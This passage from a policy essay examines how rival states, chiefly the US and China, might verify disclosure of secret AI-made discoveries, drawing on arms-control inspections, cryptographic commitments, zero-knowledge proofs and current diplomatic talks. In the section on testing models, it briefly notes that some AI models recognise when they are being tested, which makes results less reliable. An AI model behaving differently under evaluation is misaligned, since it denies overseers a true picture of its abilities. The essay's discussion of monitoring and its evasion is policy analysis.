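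This arrangement broke down within a few years. Russian inspectors used their visits to raise suspicions about American facilities, including a wartime plant in Indiana that Pfizer later owned. Western inspectors never got into the Russian military laboratories. Much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, so each side could interpret what it saw however it liked.

A disclosure agreement on AI would be at least as ambiguous, and it would also involve private companies. If China let American inspectors into its state laboratories, it would probably demand access to OpenAI and Anthropic in return. Concern about business secrets has already helped to defeat one inspection scheme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention on the grounds that it would miss cheats and expose confidential business information, the two halves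 of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange voluntary yearly declarations, and one of the forms encourages them to publish the results of relevant biological research. For decades, fewer than half filed any declaration. Members gained little by filing and faced no penalty if they didn't.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

A more hopeful precedent comes from research on dismantling nuclear weapons. Inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, while its owner wants to hide the design. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to satisfy both.

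A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. The pattern would normally reveal the design, so the owner secretly gives each detector a starting count that cancels the pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector and 450 reach another. The owner starts the first at 700 and the second at 550. With a real warhead, both finish at about 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If a fake lets 500 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector finishes at 1,200.

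The owner could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a warhead that they have good reason to believe is real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors randomly choose which set goes behind each object. An owner with a fake has a 50% chance of escaping detection each time, and about a 3% chance of escaping it five times in a row. In a 2016 experiment, a team that included Glaser and Goldston used the method to tell apart arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

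This shows that inspectors can sometimes check a secret without learning it. But the method only works on an object that the owner presents for inspection, so it can't find a hidden warhead. It also requires a genuine example for comparison, which doesn't exist for a new discovery.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed list of possible checks on AI research, describing 28. The institute favours halting the development of superintelligence. Two earlier reports concentrate on large computing sites: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), from RAND, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin School.

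All three are about limits on AI development, not secret discoveries. Under a halt, an inspector who finds a forbidden experiment has found a violation. A disclosure agreement would allow the research and forbid hiding the results, so an inspector who found a model working on number theory would not have found a violation.

The table adapts some of their methods to secret discoveries.

| What inspectors observe | What it could catch | How a state could evade it |
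|---|---|---|
| Chips and power use at large sites | A big undeclared research programme | Use small or hidden sites |
| Tasks that declared sites run | Codebreaking at a site meant for medicine | Disguise the task or run it elsewhere |
| Research records | Results missing from a declaration | Keep some work out of the records |
| What staff tell them | A hidden programme or stock of results | Tell very few people |
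| How well AI models perform | Abilities that published work doesn't explain | Withhold the best model |

Large data centres are easier to find than small ones, because they use a lot of power and satellites can photograph them. But Scher cites research finding that developers made about half the technical advances behind two leading AI models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips can provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size and considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a treaty. Counting chips could still give a rival a rough idea of how many discoveries a state might be making, though not what they were.

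At declared sites, software could scan AI models' prompts and answers and report to inspectors only whether the work broke a rule, which would protect ordinary secrets. But researchers could split a codebreaking problem into pieces that look like harmless mathematics, and each country would have to trust the software. Baker and colleagues propose several independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, so that one failure wouldn't ruin the system. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or needs far more testing.

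Records would be more useful for a disclosure agreement than for a halt. Scher suggests that developers could log their code in a signed record that they can't secretly rewrite. A similar record could cover discoveries. Suppose a site records 1,000 results in a year and disguises 20 of them with false descriptions. Inspectors who open 50 entries at random have nearly a two-thirds chance of finding at least one of the 20. They would also read some genuine secrets, so a state would probably want to exclude its most sensitive work, and the excluded records would be the obvious place to hide other discoveries.

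Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find hidden projects. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports this view. An American scheme for reporting financial crime usually pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money the government recovers, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a treaty could offer similar rewards, and asylum for a whistleblower's family. But the Soviet programme needed thousands of staff, whereas AI agents could do most of the work on a hidden discovery, leaving only a few people who could report it.

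Inspectors might also interview staff or demand to see a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which can't refuse. No country has ever used this right. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and might face the same demand in return.

Scher proposes that, under a halt, outside inspectors test AI models for improvements that permitted research can't explain. To detect hoarded discoveries, inspectors could give a state's model a set of open problems and compare its answers with what the state had published. It would be suspicious if the model solved hundreds of problems whose solutions the state hadn't published, but this would show only that the state could have made the discoveries, not that it had. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes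 the results less reliable. A codebreaking test might also give the inspectors a working attack.

### Fixing the date of a secret

Cryptography can help with results that a state chooses to declare. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv" to establish that he had made a discovery about springs. Two years later he rearranged them into a Latin sentence, *ut tensio, sic vis*, meaning that force grows in proportion to stretch.

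A modern version uses a hash, a short string calculated from a file. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the word "hello" gives a string that starts with 2cf24dba, while "hello world" gives one that starts with b94d27b9. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same string. A government could therefore publish the hash of a discovery today and the discovery itself in five years. Anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the file hadn't changed.

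A very short secret needs extra protection. If a government published the hash of the sentence "P-256 is broken", a rival could hash likely sentences until one matched. The government can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

A published hash would have settled historians' doubts about when GCHQ invented public-key cryptography. But a hash shows only that a file existed by a certain date. The file could be wrong, and others could have made the same discovery earlier. Hashes could also make secrecy more attractive, because scientists could delay publication without losing credit. So an agreement would need to set a date for releasing the file behind each hash.

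### Proving a result without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they hold a result without revealing anything else about it. Here is a small example with the number 35. The prover knows a secret number, 8. Its square, 64, leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 35, and the prover publishes the 29. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding a suitable secret from the published remainder is as hard as factoring. The proof then goes as follows:

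- The prover picks a random number, say 4, squares it and sends the remainder, 16.
- The checker tosses a coin and asks for either the random number, 4, or that number multiplied by the secret, which is 32.
- If the answer is 4, the checker confirms that its square is 16. If the answer is 32, the checker confirms that 32² and 16 × 29 leave the same remainder when divided by 35. Both leave 9.

Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one of the two questions, so they fail half the time. After 20 rounds, each with a new random number, their chance of passing by luck is less than one in a million. In each round, the checker sees either a random number or the secret multiplied by a random number that stays hidden, but never the secret itself.

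The same idea works for theorems. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built zkPi, which lets someone show that they have a correct Lean proof of a statement without revealing the proof. It could handle only a minority of the theorems in Lean's main mathematics library, so it might not be able to handle a long proof by an AI.

A state with a fast way to factor large numbers could prove it more simply, by asking a rival to choose a large number and sending back the factors. After either demonstration, the rival would know to stop using RSA.

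### Google's hidden circuits

Google used a zero-knowledge proof for its estimate of the resources needed for a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) calculated that a future quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (quantum bits) could break the curve that protects Bitcoin in about nine minutes. Earlier estimates required nearly 20 times as many qubits. They wanted people to know how close the threat was, but worried that publishing the circuits, the detailed instructions for the attack, would help attackers.

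Google therefore published the hash of each hidden circuit and a proof of what the circuit could do. A checking program ran the circuit on about 9,000 random inputs, counted its qubits and operations, and reported only that the circuit had given the right answers and stayed within stated limits. Google derived the inputs from the circuit itself, which made it hard to choose easy ones. A circuit that gave wrong answers for 0.1% of inputs would have had about a 1 in 8,300 chance of passing.

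The proof covered one important step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. The rest of the estimate relies on known methods and assumptions about quantum hardware. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof revealed two facts about their design, though they thought neither would surprise an expert.

In April the security company Trail of Bits, in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), showed that flaws in the checking program let the company forge a proof with better figures than Google's. Google fixed the flaws, and its scientific claims stood. Two rival governments would each have to examine the checking software closely, and a spy agency that found a flaw might prefer to keep it secret.

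The secrecy also didn't last. By early June, about two months after Google's announcement, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) had published circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 11% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. In September the organisers of a public competition reported a circuit that needed fewer qubits and fewer of these operations than either (*ECDSA.Fail*, 2026). Several of the people who made the key improvements worked with AI agents, according to *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026).

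Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who designed the original circuits, gave his own account in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He found the improvement, and Google kept it secret for most of a year before announcing it. The main technique was already in one of his team's earlier papers, and other researchers learned from the announcement that the problem was worth attacking. Gidney concluded that his team should simply have published. This is only one case, but a government that uses such a proof to impress a rival should expect the rival to start looking for the method.

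Neither a hash nor a zero-knowledge proof can reveal what a state hasn't declared. A government with 100 secret discoveries could publish hashes and valid proofs for five of them, and nobody would learn anything about the other 95. It could also prove that it had disclosed everything in a particular log, but it couldn't prove that it had no second log.

### Telling each other about shared flaws

States might do better with narrower bargains. In the simplest, two states would each report flaws in systems they both depend on, such as Linux or the encryption that protects international banking.

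Suppose each government can gain v a year by hiding such flaws and spying on the other, and loses c a year when the other does the same to it. If c is larger than v, both are better off when neither hides anything, but each is tempted to cheat. Let m be the chance each year that a cheat gets caught, after which both sides go back to hoarding for good. Let δ be the value that a government puts on next year compared with this one. Honesty then pays if:

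m > v(1 − δ) / δ(c − v)

With invented values of 3 for v, 5 for c and 0.9 for δ, a state does better by being honest if the chance of getting caught cheating is above 17% a year, so even quite poor monitoring can be enough. If c falls to 3.5, the chance must be above 67%. If c falls to 3.2, a state does better by cheating even if it is always caught.

So these agreements suit flaws that hurt both sides badly, but not a flaw in a radar that only the rival uses, because the state that finds it loses nothing if it stays open. Cheating would still be difficult to catch. Investigators may be able to show who used a flaw in an attack, but a government that only stores a flaw leaves no such trace.

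A weak version of this bargain already exists. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should encourage people to report computer flaws responsibly and share information about fixes. The rule is voluntary, and nobody checks whether states follow it. China also requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days, which gives Americans a reason to doubt that sharing would be mutual.

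### Agreeing on a release date

A state could also promise to publish certain discoveries after a fixed time. Geneticists made a similar promise in 1996, when the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed in Bermuda to release new stretches of human DNA sequence, preferably within 24 hours. Each laboratory had its own part of the genome to sequence, so others could see when results were missing, and funders could withhold money from any laboratory that held back.

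Governments can't list in advance everything their AI systems might discover, but they could agree on a list of open problems, like the 4,000 that OpenAI compiled privately. They could then divide the problems among their AI systems and publish the answers after six months. A government could still solve a problem and claim to have failed. Giving each important problem to systems in two countries would make that riskier, because the other country's system might find the answer.

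If details of an encryption weakness could be released only after both countries had replaced the affected systems, the slower country would control the timetable. A final deadline could leave that country exposed, so it would probably demand to be told which systems to replace well before it was shown the attack.

### Sharing laboratories

The Cold War offers one good example of rivals disclosing secret research and then checking each other's claims. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, visited the British atomic laboratory at Harwell and described Soviet work on controlled fusion, which aims to produce power from the same kind of reaction as the hydrogen bomb. Britain and the United States had kept much of their fusion research secret. By the time of a 1958 UN conference in Geneva, all three countries had made most of their fusion research public.

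In the late 1960s Soviet scientists reported unusually high temperatures in their tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine. Many Western scientists doubted the reports, so in 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and measured the temperature. The measurements confirmed the Soviet claim, and laboratories elsewhere soon began building tokamaks.

Disclosure worked for fusion power because every country's research had stalled and the technology looked far from military use. A country that published got help with its own problems. But the British could check only a machine that the Soviets wanted them to see. Many AI discoveries in medicine or energy might suit a similar exchange, but attacks on encryption clearly wouldn't.

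A joint laboratory goes further, because scientists from both countries see the results as they appear. Either country can still run a better AI system at home, but each has regular contact with people who know what the other is working on, which may be more useful than a formal inspection. A joint laboratory also gives spies more opportunities, and American security agencies already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models.

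### Pledges for particular fields

Governments could also promise not to keep secrets in a few named fields, but they will probably agree most readily on the fields where agreement matters least. Pure mathematics would be easy to include because a government gives up little by publishing a theorem about prime numbers. A promise to disclose ways of attacking nuclear command systems would be much more valuable, but a government that had found one would have the most to lose by revealing it, and its rival couldn't check whether it was hiding one.

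An easy pledge could still give officials practice with declarations, and an exposed lie would be a useful warning. A promise not to attack nuclear command systems might be more realistic than a promise to disclose every flaw in them. Neither side could verify a no-attack promise in peacetime, but both would have a strong interest in keeping it.

A rule for named fields would also need to deal with results that belong to more than one field, like the refutation in theoretical computer science that helped to attack lattice encryption. If a government could reclassify a result from "mathematics" to "codebreaking" whenever it became useful, the pledge would only require it to disclose results it didn't want to keep secret.

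### What could states offer in return?

Publication already brings scientific credit and useful work by outsiders, but these rewards go mostly to scientists, and the agency that gives up a secret may get nothing. Governments could also offer money. From 1994, an international centre in Moscow, funded largely by the United States, the European Union and Japan, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. The money gave them a reason to work openly, but the centre depended on Russia's political goodwill, and Russia left in 2015.

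Paying for each discovery would work less well. A government could split one result into ten papers, or hold results back until the price rose. Access to computing power might be a better reward because other states could later withdraw it.

The United States seems unlikely to offer China more advanced chips, though. It kept export controls on chips out of its September 2026 proposal for an AI alert system, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). If China is determined to make its own chips, access to slightly better American ones may not persuade it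 to disclose much.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are talking about AI, but neither has publicly proposed that they share discoveries. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. China's commerce ministry confirmed that they held another dialogue in September 2026, the first within their trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed later that month to set up a safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

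The United States and China also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but there appears to be no public report that it met. Bessent said on November 10 that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep people in control of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the two governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

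When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

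The two sides could use the incident channel to report shared flaws if they agreed that a discovery can count as an incident. The encryption weaknesses that American companies found in 2026 would be a hard case, because a warning might help China protect its banks but could also reveal more to Chinese codebreakers than the NSA's public list already has.

Wider agreement looks less likely. At Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect laboratories or require governments to publish. A separate UN process on military AI has no inspectors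 either.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reported that decisions on tariff cuts and the future of the US-China trade truce will probably wait until then.
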